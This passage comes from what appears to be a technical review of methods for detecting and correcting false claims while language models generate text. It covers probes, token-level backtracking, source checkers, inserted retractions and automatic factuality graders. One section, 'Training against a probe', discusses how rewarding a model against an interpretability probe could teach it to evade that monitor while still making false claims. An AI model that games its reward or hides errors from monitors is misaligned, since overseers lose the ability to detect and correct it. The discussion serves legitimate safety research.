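At a precision of about 44%, as in the earlier example of six false names and dates among 60, low markers would help Qwen, harm Llama and Mistral, and barely affect Phi-4. Comparing low markers with a 95% marker also slightly overstates their benefit. Llama recovered 13.4% of the time with its own figures left in place, so the low marker added only 7.4 points.

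Instructing the model to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence was below 50% strengthened its response to the marker. With the 10% marker, Llama recovered from 32.5% of errors but continued only 53% of correct solutions correctly, compared with 76% under the 95% marker. It used words that signal reconsideration in 92% of its continuations, whether the marked step was wrong or right. Like belief steering, the marker makes the model question its text but doesn't help it tell errors from correct steps.

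Theron didn't compare the percentages the models wrote with token probabilities or probes, so some errors may have been detectable inside the models even though the percentages didn't drop.

### From mathematics to facts

Most of these experiments use mathematics, where the prompt often contains the information needed to correct an error. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, the question gives an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay, and the altered solution uses 1.5. The model finds the mistake by rereading the question. But if a model writes that Marta Lindqvist was born in 1891, the prompt contains no date to check this against. The model can only recall the year again, which doesn't help if it learned the wrong one.

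Yang and Jia's Wikidata questions are closer to the maths problems in this respect, because each question states a birthplace that the answer must match. Their results therefore probably apply best to claims that conflict with something else in the text.

The mechanism seems to work in both domains. Yang and Jia took 188 school maths solutions that Llama had got wrong and pushed its belief towards "false" around the first mistake, and 38% then ended correctly. Pushing it towards "true" also corrected 18%, probably because any disturbance can change a solution that was otherwise certain to fail. The direction of the push therefore accounts for about 20 of the 38 percentage points.

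Whether an error is planted or natural may matter more than its subject. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's text. Llama-3.1-8B then gave the right answer for 10.8% of 130 factual errors and 4.3% of 138 maths errors, both far below its 65% on planted school maths errors. Some of these failures occur because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Yang and Jia's filter excludes such cases, so their recall figures cover only errors that a model has the knowledge to catch.

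Models can leave factual errors in someone else's text unchallenged, even errors they can recognize. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models push back less on a user's false statement when the user is seeking information than when the user asks them to verify it. They also push back less when the statement is attributed to a textbook than to a friend. Showing a model its own claim as if the user had written it may therefore not be enough to make the model challenge it. Asking directly about the claim is a safer check, as it was for ChatGPT's and GPT-4's snowballed errors.

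### What "wait" means in a reasoning model

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often write "Wait, no" while reasoning. If that phrase reliably followed an error, a monitor could detect errors just by looking for it.

There is good evidence that much of models' use of "wait" is habit. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word through the training of open models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Maths accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. When such models were instead fine-tuned on other models' reasoning, 13 of 14 picked it up. Models can therefore become much better at maths without the word, and they mostly learn it by imitation.

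*First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reflections models produce after reaching a first answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% of these reflections changed a wrong answer into a right one, and models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. A low rate is partly inevitable because a correct first answer needs no correction. The count also excludes any mistakes the model fixed before reaching that answer. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes reflections that only confirm a correct answer already given, and *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes models stuck in loops of needless checking.

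Other experiments show that such words also depend on the model's internal state. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a probe to track R1's confidence in its final answer. Backtracking and similar turns appeared twice as often in responses where the probe did not show high confidence throughout. This shows that such turns accompany doubt, which a hard question may cause as easily as a mistake.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) provide causal evidence that activations tracking how well a task is going affect whether a model backtracks. They had a Claude model write 300 conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule and learns after each attempt whether it was right. By comparing Qwen3-8B's activations before and after success, they found a direction that indicates whether things are going well. On competition maths problems, activations along this direction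 dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Lowering activations along the direction made backtracking more common, and raising them suppressed it. This closely parallels belief steering, in a model that reasons at length. As with belief steering, however, the direction tracks the model's confidence, which may be misplaced.

The two readings are compatible, since a model can learn a word by imitation and still use it more when its confidence drops. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found that the activations just before "wait" influence whether the model starts again, recalls a fact, expresses uncertainty or double-checks. *Oops, Wait* (2026) groups uses of the word by whether they come before or after the point where the answer suddenly becomes probable. The earlier uses usually extend or revise the reasoning, while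 the later ones usually check a result the model has reached.

Kou and colleagues also tested whether "wait" and similar words signal errors. They gave models matching pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether such a word appeared within two sentences. In OLMo-3, an open model, reinforcement learning made these words better indicators of whether a step was wrong, but also made them more frequent after correct steps.

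An alarm can improve in this sense and still become less trustworthy. Suppose, with invented figures, that training raises the chance that a model writes "wait" from 30% to 70% after a wrong step and from 5% to 15% after a correct one. If 20 of 1,000 steps are wrong, "wait" would follow 14 wrong steps instead of 6, but also 147 correct steps instead of 49. The share of alarms that follow an error would fall from 11% to 9%. A monitor could use "wait" as a reason to check the previous step, but not as proof that the step was wrong.

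## Building systems that correct text during generation

Models seldom retract false claims on their own, so a designer who wants corrections has to build a mechanism for them. The system can erase the false claim and have the model rewrite that part, which gives the reader a clean text and removes the false words from the prefix. Alternatively, it can leave the claim in place and have the model retract it in the next sentence. This makes the answer longer and keeps the false words in the prefix, but unlike erasure, it still works after the reader has seen the claim.

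### Deleting a few tokens

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, built an early erasure system called CoBa. It is based on the idea that a model often goes wrong before it writes the first false word. In their example, a model summarises a text about someone who lives with a dog. After "I live", the model's most likely next word is "in", but the text names no place, so any completion of "I live in" is likely to be a guess.

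CoBa detects this because no next token has a high probability. If the token the model picks has a probability below a threshold (0.2 for one of the two models tested), the software rejects it and tries another. If no candidate passes, it deletes the previous token and tries alternatives to it. In the example, it deletes "in" and tries "with", and the model finishes the sentence with "my dog". A second version also rejects tokens whose meaning is far from every word in the source.

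On news articles, the first version of CoBa raised an automated faithfulness score for summaries from 0.765 to 0.821, and the second raised it to 0.865. For fewer than 3% of summaries, CoBa backtracked so often that it stopped trying to correct the text and wrote an ordinary summary. Because CoBa relies on token probability, it can delete good wording that the model considers unlikely, and it misses errors to which the model gives high probability.

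### Starting the reply again

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained the model to produce a special reset token once its reply had turned unsafe. The software then discards everything before that token and shows the user only what follows. They built the method for harmful requests, where it cut Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies from 5.2% to 1.5%, and did not test it on false claims.

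After training to imitate examples, the model reset in only 0.2% of its replies to the safety test prompts. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies raised this to about half. Many of those resets probably discarded harmless text, since only about one reply in twenty was unsafe without the method. On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. On ordinary prompts, the model almost never reset.

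A reset discards too much of a long factual answer. If a biography made forty claims and got one date wrong, the model would discard all forty. The discarded text also stays in the model's context, even though the user never sees it. That can help a model avoid repeating something unsafe, but a false date left in the context could influence the new version.

### Checking unfinished text against a source

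A system can also act before it generates a false token, so it has nothing to delete. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) does this for summaries with a small model that checks whether a source document supports the text so far. Natural language inference models, which perform this kind of check, normally work on complete sentences. *PrefixNLI* extends the task to unfinished ones by counting a prefix as supported if it could still be completed into a sentence that the source supports. If the article is about a former goalkeeper called Nicky, "Former goalkeeper" passes but "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" fails.

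At each step, the checker gives every likely next token $y$ a probability $p_y$ that the source supports the text with $y$ added. If $p_y$ is below 0.5, the software lowers the number $f(s,y)$ from which the model computes the token's probability:

$$f(s,y) \leftarrow f(s,y) + \lambda \ln\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ and $p_y = 0.1$, the token's probability relative to tokens that pass falls to one ninth of what it was. The table gives results for summaries of BBC-style news articles from the XSum collection. A separate model judged whether the source supported each summary sentence.

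| Llama model writing the summary | Supported sentences, without checker | Supported sentences, with checker | Seconds per summary, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7% | 74.8% | 1.7 and 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 76.2% | 82.4% | 3.1 and 5.4 |
| 8 billion | 81.5% | 87.0% | 5.3 and 7.2 |

The 3-billion-parameter model with the checker was about as faithful and as fast as the 8-billion-parameter model without it, and needed half the memory. The checker made generation 1.4 to 2.9 times slower across the two collections tested. An older method, which completes the whole summary for each candidate token before evaluating that token, took about 26 times as long as PrefixNLI. It was also less accurate, because errors in the completion counted against prefixes that were still correct.

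The checker is weak at the start of a sentence, where early detection would help most. In the first third of a sentence, its F1 score for unsupported text was only 27, compared with 5 for an ordinary inference model. It also can't always help once the model has begun a sentence that the source can't complete. Suppose the source gives no birth details for Marta Lindqvist and the model has written "Lindqvist was born in". If every town and year gets the same low score, the penalties cancel out and the model guesses anyway. The training data label every prefix before the false words as supported, so they don't train the checker to flag "born in", although Liu and colleagues' backtracking could delete "in".

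Both methods depend on a source document. When a model writes about Lindqvist from memory, the checker has nothing to compare the text with.

### The cost of holding text back

PrefixNLI can show each token as soon as the model samples it, unless it runs with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts open at once. Any system that deletes tokens has to delay showing them, or the reader will see them disappear.

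A system can delay text briefly with little effect on most readers. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the system holds back one sentence of 25 tokens, the first word appears half a second later. Rewriting a sentence takes another half second. Adults read about four words a second, the figure used to plan the system in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, most readers would still be on an earlier sentence during the rewrite. The probes described earlier can score a name or date soon enough after the model writes it to fit within this delay.

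Some errors become apparent only paragraphs later, for instance when a new date contradicts an old one. Holding back the whole answer would allow the system to correct them before the reader sees them, but would remove the benefit of displaying text as the model writes it. If the system deletes a claim after the reader has seen it, the reader may go on believing it and never learn why it disappeared. A system that displays text promptly therefore needs some form of visible retraction, even if it also deletes text.

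### Maintain, retract or correct

The most fully developed system for visible retraction comes from Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), they combined probes with further training of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Their system handles a false claim in three steps:

1. The two detection probes described earlier locate each checkable claim and flag it if its score is at least 0.7.
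2. In a separate context, the software tells the model that a grader has flagged this claim in a student's text. The model chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage to match.
3. If the model chose to retract or correct, the software inserts that passage straight after the claim, and the model continues from there.

In the published procedure, the model drafts the answer up to a length limit, and then the probes scan it. The inserted passages open with phrases such as "actually, let me check that". After each insertion, the model rewrites the rest of the answer, but the false claim stays visible.

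The model needs the option to retract a claim instead of correcting it, because corrections are much harder. Before training, Gemma tried to correct 48% of the false claims it was shown, stood by 40% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of its corrections fixed the error, and 73% failed to address it, while 69% of its retractions withdrew what was wrong. To retract a claim, the model only has to identify what is wrong, but to correct it, the model must also know the true fact.

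### Rewarding a good correction

Prasad and colleagues then improved these responses with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make highly rewarded responses more likely. The model wrote 32 responses for each flagged claim. A third probe estimated whether a correction had fixed the error, and a fourth estimated whether a retraction had withdrawn the right claim. These estimates served as the reward.

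The maximum reward was 0.65 for a retraction and 0.95 for a correction, so that the model would correct a claim when it knew the answer. An adjustable penalty steered it towards six corrections for every four retractions. Unreadable responses lost 0.2, while vague responses and those that stood by the claim received no reward.

The probes were trained on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that checked claims with web searches. Using Gemini directly as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 in search fees, while running the probes cost about $3,800. The probe figure excludes the training labels, for which Gemini checked almost five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 responses. At the same price per request, the labels would cost about $58,000, which reduces the saving on a first run from about ninetyfold to about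 sixfold, though later runs can reuse them.

Gemma's own written judgments were a poor substitute for the probes. When the untrained model wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim, it handled 34% of the false claims properly if the probes picked the response, and 22% if Gemma graded the responses instead. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made the model produce more false claims.

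### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The complete system reduced false claims by 58% on 999 test questions. The table shows the average number of false claims per answer, calculated from three runs in which the probes chose the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim.

| System | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
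| Trained model, passages inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after counting repairs | 7.4 | 13 points |

The last row subtracts the false claims that the model properly corrected or retracted, and adds one for each true claim it wrongly challenged. Choosing among 32 responses made little difference, since a single response per claim gave a reduction of about 57%.

The 10-point improvement from training alone did not come from making fewer claims. With nothing inserted, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6. Inserting passages lowered the number to 59.1. At an unchanged error rate, that drop would have removed only about one false claim, but six disappeared.

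Most of the benefit therefore appears in text written after the corrections. Prasad and colleagues offer two explanations. Correcting a claim may prevent later errors that depend on it, or the inserted passages may make the model more cautious in general, because a model tends to continue in the manner of the text before it.

The second explanation fits the evidence better. Inserting passages by the untrained model still reduced later false claims by about a quarter, although only 21% of those passages properly dealt with the error. If the benefit came from repairing early errors, such poor repairs should have had a much smaller effect. Fine-tuning a model to imitate good corrections and retractions had nearly the same effect on later text as reinforcement learning (33 points), but did not reduce the errors the model made when nothing was inserted. The second explanation also agrees with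 the earlier evidence that a wrong fact in a biography rarely causes the next one. Inserting similar passages after randomly chosen claims would be a more direct test.

A designer who doesn't want corrections to interrupt the text could keep them separate, for example as notes in the margin. With separate corrections, the total reduction was only 31%, because the corrections could no longer affect what the model wrote next.

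### What happens to a flagged claim

The earlier figures for this monitor, 85% of alarms correct and 56% of false claims caught, come from answers with passages inserted. Of the false claims the monitor caught, the model fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. A typical answer contained 9.6 false claims. The monitor missed about four of these, and the model fixed or properly retracted about three and mishandled about two.

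The monitor also flagged about one true claim per answer. Before training, Gemma stood by these claims 29% to 44% of the time. After training, it almost never did, because training never rewarded doing so. Nearly every false alarm therefore led to a mistaken correction or retraction. Readers would see about six interruptions per answer, and only about half of them would properly deal with a false claim.

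This tradeoff is still worthwhile for Gemma, which got more than a quarter of its claims wrong, but a more accurate model would gain less. Suppose a model makes 60 claims per answer, two of them false, and the probes and responses work as well as they did for Gemma. The system would repair 0.65 false claims per answer and wrongly challenge about 1.1 true ones. Any benefit would have to come from greater caution in later text. Rewarding the model for keeping true claims when challenged would be an obvious improvement.

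In about 3% of answers, the interruptions derailed the text. One question was about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. After an early correction that Gemini judged successful, the model wrongly wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues think a more capable model, trained with corrections already in its text, would avoid this. In an earlier version, the monitor sometimes fired again right after an insertion and caused a loop, which they stopped by adding line breaks.

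The trained model's general abilities changed little, though its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. A more serious concern is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the model may have learned to match Gemini's judgments even where they were wrong. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Training against a probe

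Rewarding a model for a good probe score could teach it to evade the probe. It might keep making false claims but represent them differently, and developers could then no longer use the probe to monitor it. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the more general worry that optimising against a tool for reading a model's internals eventually degrades the tool.

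Prasad and colleagues' main safeguard is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processes text written by the model in training, and the probes score the copy's activations. Changes to the trained model's activations therefore can't raise its reward unless they also change its text. Other checks reject unreadable text, and a penalty discourages large departures from the model's earlier behaviour.

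The safeguard seems to have worked. The share of flagged false claims that the model handled properly rose from 17% to 52% with one response per claim and nothing inserted. Gemini graded the responses, and its grades were not part of the reward. The reward probes also picked equally good responses when they ran on the trained model's own activations. The monitor caught 62% of false claims in the original model's text and 61% in the trained model's.

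Even with the copy frozen, the model can still find wording that the probe misclassifies. A fluent but wrong correction might produce the same activations in the copy as a right one, and more training gives the model more chances to find such wording. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation could change the result. The monitoring probes were tested less severely than the reward probes, because the model was never rewarded for avoiding a flag.

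How a developer uses the probe also matters. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, another forum post, distinguishes using a probe's score as a reward from letting training calculate how each activation affects that score. The second method provides much more precise information about how to defeat the probe. The post also cautions against retraining the probe repeatedly during training, since this could remove every form of the signal a probe can find. If developers use a single frozen probe instead, they can probably train a new one afterwards that still detects the signal.

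Commenters on the post reply that developers need a detector kept out of training, because otherwise they can't tell whether bad behaviour has gone or is merely hidden. One commenter expects reinforcement learning to be worse than the more direct method, because the model might learn to avoid many probes at once. These are predictions, and the post's main argument is that researchers should test them.

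A probe's score can also rise without any evasion, because the score is a poor guide to the goal. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports such a case in robot control. In a small pilot, features inside the robot's model were associated with success. The researchers then chose actions that scored much higher on those features, but the robot did not become more successful. No training was involved, so the model could not have learned to hide anything.

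### Do readers believe the correction?

If a system retracts a claim instead of erasing it before the reader sees it, the reader has to stop believing something they have just read. Psychologists have long studied how well retractions work. In the classic experiment, people read a series of statements about a warehouse fire, in which an early statement suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws it. People often keep using the withdrawn cause to explain what happened, which is known as the continued-influence effect. This happens even in people who remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

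*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* summarises the usual finding that a correction makes people rely less on a false claim, but often still more than people who never read the claim. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes the usual reduction as slight.

The wording of the correction matters too. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eye movements of 74 students as they read short news stories in two parts. The first part might say that someone had lit a bushfire deliberately. The second part left this claim uncorrected, gave lightning as the cause, or reminded readers of the arson report before ruling it out and attributing the fire to lightning. The students then answered questions that measured how much they still relied on the first claim, such as whether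 it would be lawful to punish someone for the fire.

| Second part of the story | Reliance on the false claim (0 to 1) | Recalled the true cause | Recalled that the cause had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | – | – |
| True cause only | 0.55 | 65% | 32% |
| Reminder of the false claim, then the true cause | 0.49 | 77% | 53% |

Repeating the false claim made the correction more effective here, though it might seem likely to strengthen the claim. A model should therefore write "Lindqvist did not win the Norrland Medal in 1934, as stated above", rather than continue with a different account. Prasad and colleagues' training encourages this because it rewards the model for a correction or retraction only if the model states what was wrong.

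Wong and colleagues had no group that never read the false claim, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the damage a correction undoes, or confirm the earlier payoff example's assumption that a retraction recovers three of the four points lost. Both corrections supplied the true cause, which a model that only retracts cannot do. The stories were news reports with the correction on a separate screen, so a correction one sentence later in a chatbot's answer might work better or worse.

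The evidence is less clear for biographies. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) describes mixed results on whether retracted claims about a person continue to affect what people think of them. One explanation is that a retracted claim persists only if it fits everything else the reader knows about the person. If so, a false claim about a medal that seems to explain why Lindqvist is remembered would be harder to retract than a wrong birth year.

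Readers may not like the corrections that help them most. In Cheng and colleagues' system, a tiny model on a device such as a watch writes the first few words of a reply, which appear immediately, and a larger model continues from there. The larger model can't erase a bad opening, so it has to recover in the text that follows. Fifteen people ranked three ways of doing this. They put a natural change of direction first, a joke second and a sentence marked "Correction:" last. The study didn't test what they believed afterwards, and a smooth change of direction could leave readers unaware that the opening was wrong.

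## Choosing between the actions and testing the result

A system that detects false claims still has to decide what to do about them. If an answer contains 60 claims and 9 are false, a monitor with a recall of 0.56 and a precision of 0.85, as in Prasad and colleagues' live test, flags about 5 of the false claims and misses the other 4. It also flags about 1 of the 51 true claims.

### Five responses to the same flags

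The payoffs are the same as earlier. A true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses $c = 4$. A hedged claim earns 0.6 if true and loses 1 if false. Retracting a false claim recovers 3 of the 4 points, and retracting a true one loses 2. A claim that the system deletes before the reader sees it scores 0.

- **Ignore the flags:** $51 - 4 \times 9 = 15$
- **Delete the flagged claims:** $50 - 4 \times 4 = 34$
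- **Hedge them:** $34 + 0.6 - 5 = 29.6$
- **Retract them:** $34 - 5 - 1 = 28$
- **End the answer at the first flag:** $34/7 \approx 4.9$

The last figure assumes that false claims and flags occur at random positions. Six flags then divide the 54 unflagged claims into seven stretches of equal average length, and the reader sees only the first stretch.

Deleting a flagged claim is better than hedging it because the claim has about a one in six chance of being true. Hedging would be better only if that chance were above 0.625, which would require the monitor's precision to fall below 37.5%.

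Retraction matters once the reader has seen a claim, because it is then too late to delete it. The total of 28 points for retraction holds only if every retraction withdraws the right thing. If 42% of the responses to real errors fail, as they did in Prasad and colleagues' system, the total drops to 21.7, which is still better than ignoring the flags.

These calculations assume the rest of the answer stays the same, but a retraction may make the model more careful afterwards. Turning an undetected false claim into a true one adds 5 points, so successful retractions would score higher than deletion if they also prevented two such errors.

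### Changing the cost and the position of errors

In the next table, the penalty for a false claim ranges from 0.25 to 15 points. If the system hedges or retracts the claim, the penalty is always a quarter of that, as it was at $c = 4$.

| Action | $c=0.25$ | $c=1$ | $c=4$ | $c=9$ | $c=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | 48.8 | 42.0 | 15.0 | −30.0 | −84.0 |
| Delete | 49.0 | **46.0** | **34.0** | **14.0** | −10.0 |
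| Hedge | **49.3** | 45.4 | 29.6 | 3.4 | −28.2 |
| Retract | 47.7 | 43.8 | 28.0 | 1.8 | −29.8 |
| End at the first flag | 7.0 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| Write nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Ignoring the flags is best when $c$ is below about 0.11, hedging is best from there to 0.48, and deletion is best from 0.48 to 12.5. Above 12.5, even the unflagged claims do more harm than good on average, because only 93% of them are true.

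The score for ending the answer depends on where the errors fall. The scores for deletion, hedging and retraction don't, because each claim counts separately. The table below compares two cases with $c = 4$, one with all nine errors in the first 15 claims and one with all nine in the last 15. It also includes a rule that deletes the first flagged claim and ends the answer at the second.

| Where the errors fall | Delete | End at the first flag | End at the second flag |
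|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 claims | **34.0** | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| Anywhere | **34.0** | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| Last 15 claims | 34.0 | 24.5 | **42.3** |

Even when the errors come last, ending the answer at the first flag scores worse than deletion, because the one false alarm usually falls among the 45 sound claims and then ends the answer after 22 of them on average. Waiting for a second flag nearly always gets the reader to the end of the sound part. At $c = 1$ deletion is best again, with 46 points against about 44, because the true claims in the last quarter are then worth keeping.

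### What a test has to report together

Payoffs depend on a value of $c$ that users may not share, so a published test should also report the quantities used to calculate them. Each row below shows a misleading result that can appear if a test leaves out one measure. The figures come from the same 60-claim answer, with errors placed at random.

| Measure | What can mislead if it is missing |
|---|---|
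| Claim precision | Ignoring the flags looks best, because it keeps all 51 true claims |
| Information kept | Ending at the first flag looks as good as deletion. Both have 93% precision, but one keeps 14% of the true claims and the other 98% |
| Number of claims | Adding 51 easy true claims raises precision from 85% to 92% without removing an error |
| Detection delay, with misses counted | If the monitor flags each error it catches one claim late, the delay looks like 1 claim. Charging each miss for the rest of the answer makes it about 14 |
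| False alarms per answer | Flagging 2% of true claims sounds rare, but about 64% of answers would contain a false alarm if the alarms are independent |
| Added latency and computation | A system that searches the web for every claim may win on accuracy while the reader waits for minutes |

A single combined score doesn't solve the problem. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses F1@K, the score by which Luo and colleagues judged their models. It sets $K$, the target number of supported claims, to the median number of claims that models make in a given domain, which is 26 for biographies. With that target, deletion scores 0.96 and ignoring the flags scores 0.92, although their payoffs are 34 and 15. An answer with 26 true claims and 2 false ones also scores 0.96, even though it leaves out 24 true claims that deletion would keep. Where a short answer would do, the measure instead favours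 long ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found that models rewarded for their FActScore, which measures only precision, consistently lost recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer covers. To reward recall as well, they sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and turned the supported ones into a checklist. Such a checklist covers only what the original model could already produce, but that is enough for a tester to measure how many supported claims a mid-answer policy discards.

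Adjusting scores for answer length can reverse a ranking of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, before and after such an adjustment. The adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters over 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The older GPT-5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment, but Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5 after it.

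Luo and colleagues report that their calibration-aware models spent up to 37% less time generating. That saving comes partly from shorter answers, since the Qwen3 models' answers became less than half as long.

### How automatic graders check claims

Checking thousands of long answers by hand is impractical, so most of these measures depend on an automatic grader. SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and discards those it classifies as irrelevant to the question. It then runs five Google searches per claim by default, and a language model labels each claim according to whether the results support it.

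VeriScore extracts only claims that a search could settle, so it skips advice, opinions and fiction. It works through the answer sentence by sentence, using the neighbouring sentences as context to replace pronouns such as "he" with names as it extracts each claim. It then uses each claim as a single search query, and a model judges the claim against up to ten results. When annotators compared claim lists from both methods, they preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

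VeriFastScore is a faster imitation, which Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, built by training an 8-billion-parameter model on VeriScore's output. It searches for each sentence instead of each claim, puts all the results into one prompt with the answer, and writes out the claims and verdicts in a single pass. This takes about 23 seconds per answer, compared with 104 for VeriScore. (The paper describes the overall speed-up as 6.6-fold, but these times imply 4.5.)

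| Grader | Where it looks | Comparison with human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | Agreed on 70% of 786 claims |
| SAFE | Five searches per claim | Agreed on 84.5% of the same claims |
| VeriScore | One search per claim | F1 of 0.84 for its trained verifier |
| VeriFastScore | One search per sentence | 8.5% of verdicts wrong in a review of 401 claims |

The first two rows come from Zhao and colleagues, whose annotators could search the whole internet. Their grader, which searches Wikipedia first and Google only if that fails, agreed with the annotators on 89.3% of the claims. More searching didn't help SAFE, partly because its five queries often returned the same pages. The last two rows are more lenient tests because people judged whether the retrieved text supported a claim, so a search that missed the right page didn't count against the grader.

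In 76% of its wrong verdicts, VeriFastScore accepted a claim that the evidence didn't support. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 models. The second figure is higher because errors partly cancel in an average. A correlation of 0.94 is high enough for a rough ranking of models, but correlation with another grader can't reveal mistakes that both graders make.

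An "unsupported" claim also isn't necessarily false. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Many of the inconclusive claims assert a link between two facts, such as that a championship win "solidified" a fighter's reputation. A search can confirm the win and the reputation without showing whether one strengthened the other.

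Errors can enter earlier, when claims are extracted from the answer. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that 12.7% of the claims SAFE extracted were incomplete, and about half of these had lost a condition that limited the original statement. SAFE also found 24.5 claims per answer and missed another 1.24. VeriFastScore left out claims in 29% of the answers that Rajendhran and colleagues reviewed, and in half of those it extracted claims only from the last few sentences. This is a serious fault in a test of mid-answer actions because the grader may skip the passage that the system changed.

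### How a grader can hide or invent a gain

Suppose that a grader rejects a share $a$ of true claims and accepts a share $b$ of false ones. If the real precision is $P$, the measured precision is

$$\hat P = (1-a)\,P + b\,(1-P)$$

so any real difference between two systems shrinks by the factor $1-a-b$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, deletion's improvement from 85% to 92.6% shows up as a rise from 79.5% to 84.8%, which is 5.3 points instead of 7.6. A real gain of 1 point would measure as 0.7. With 100 answers of 60 claims from each system, sampling error alone is about that large, so the gain could easily disappear.

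A grader can also create a gain where none exists, if its errors depend on wording. Take two systems that are both right 85% of the time, one writing exact dates and the other decades. If the grader rejects 10% of true exact claims but only 4% of true vague ones, the vaguer system appears 5.1 points better. The formula can be inverted to recover the real precision,

$$P = \frac{\hat P - b}{1-a-b}$$

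but the tester has to measure $a$ and $b$ by hand for each system separately.

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) show how large these errors can be. They tested five graders that check claims against a supplied document, using 11 collections with human labels. On summaries of media interviews, all five had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on supported and unsupported claims) between 68% and 72%. Yet GPT-4-turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, and a small specialised model overestimated it by 11.2. Errors grew when the graders scored whole answers, where one unsupported claim makes the answer count as wrong. GPT-4-turbo then underestimated one system's error rate by 29.8 points.

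Godbole and Jia also compared systems in pairs. GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs and the best open grader 20%, either by finding a significant difference that the human labels didn't show or by missing one that they did show. No grader preferred the significantly worse system. A large gain measured by a grader is therefore probably real, but a small one needs human checking. The graders also tended to accept unsupported claims that reused the document's words and to reject true ones that paraphrased it, so a policy that rewrites claims could change its score through wording alone.

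Luo and colleagues used VeriScore both to label reliability and to evaluate the trained models, which raises the same concern as Gemini's double role in Prasad and colleagues' work. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) checked for this problem in a system that consults VeriScore while it writes. People agreed with VeriScore at least as much on that system's text as on an ordinary system's. This is reassuring, but the check was small, with 95 usable judgments of single sentences.

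### Uncertainty scores on long answers

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, compared 19 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Most of these methods expect a question and a short answer, so the researchers had to adapt them to single claims from a long text. They tried three ways:

1. Score the claim as if it were the whole answer to the original question.
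2. Write a question that the claim answers, such as "When did Marta Lindqvist win the Norrland Medal?", and score the claim as the answer.
3. Write that question, have the model answer it afresh, and score the new answer. If it disagrees with the claim, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

Asking the model afresh generally worked best, and scoring the claim against the original question worked worst. Averaging over five questions per claim helped in nearly every case. The methods were still clearly weaker on long answers than on trivia, and weaker on LongFact's broad range of subjects than on biographies.

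The test used only 50 questions from each collection and took its labels from SAFE. SAFE's labels often differ from people's, so small differences between the 19 methods mean little. Asking five questions per claim would also be slow in a live system, since an answer with 60 claims would need 300 questions before any repeated sampling.

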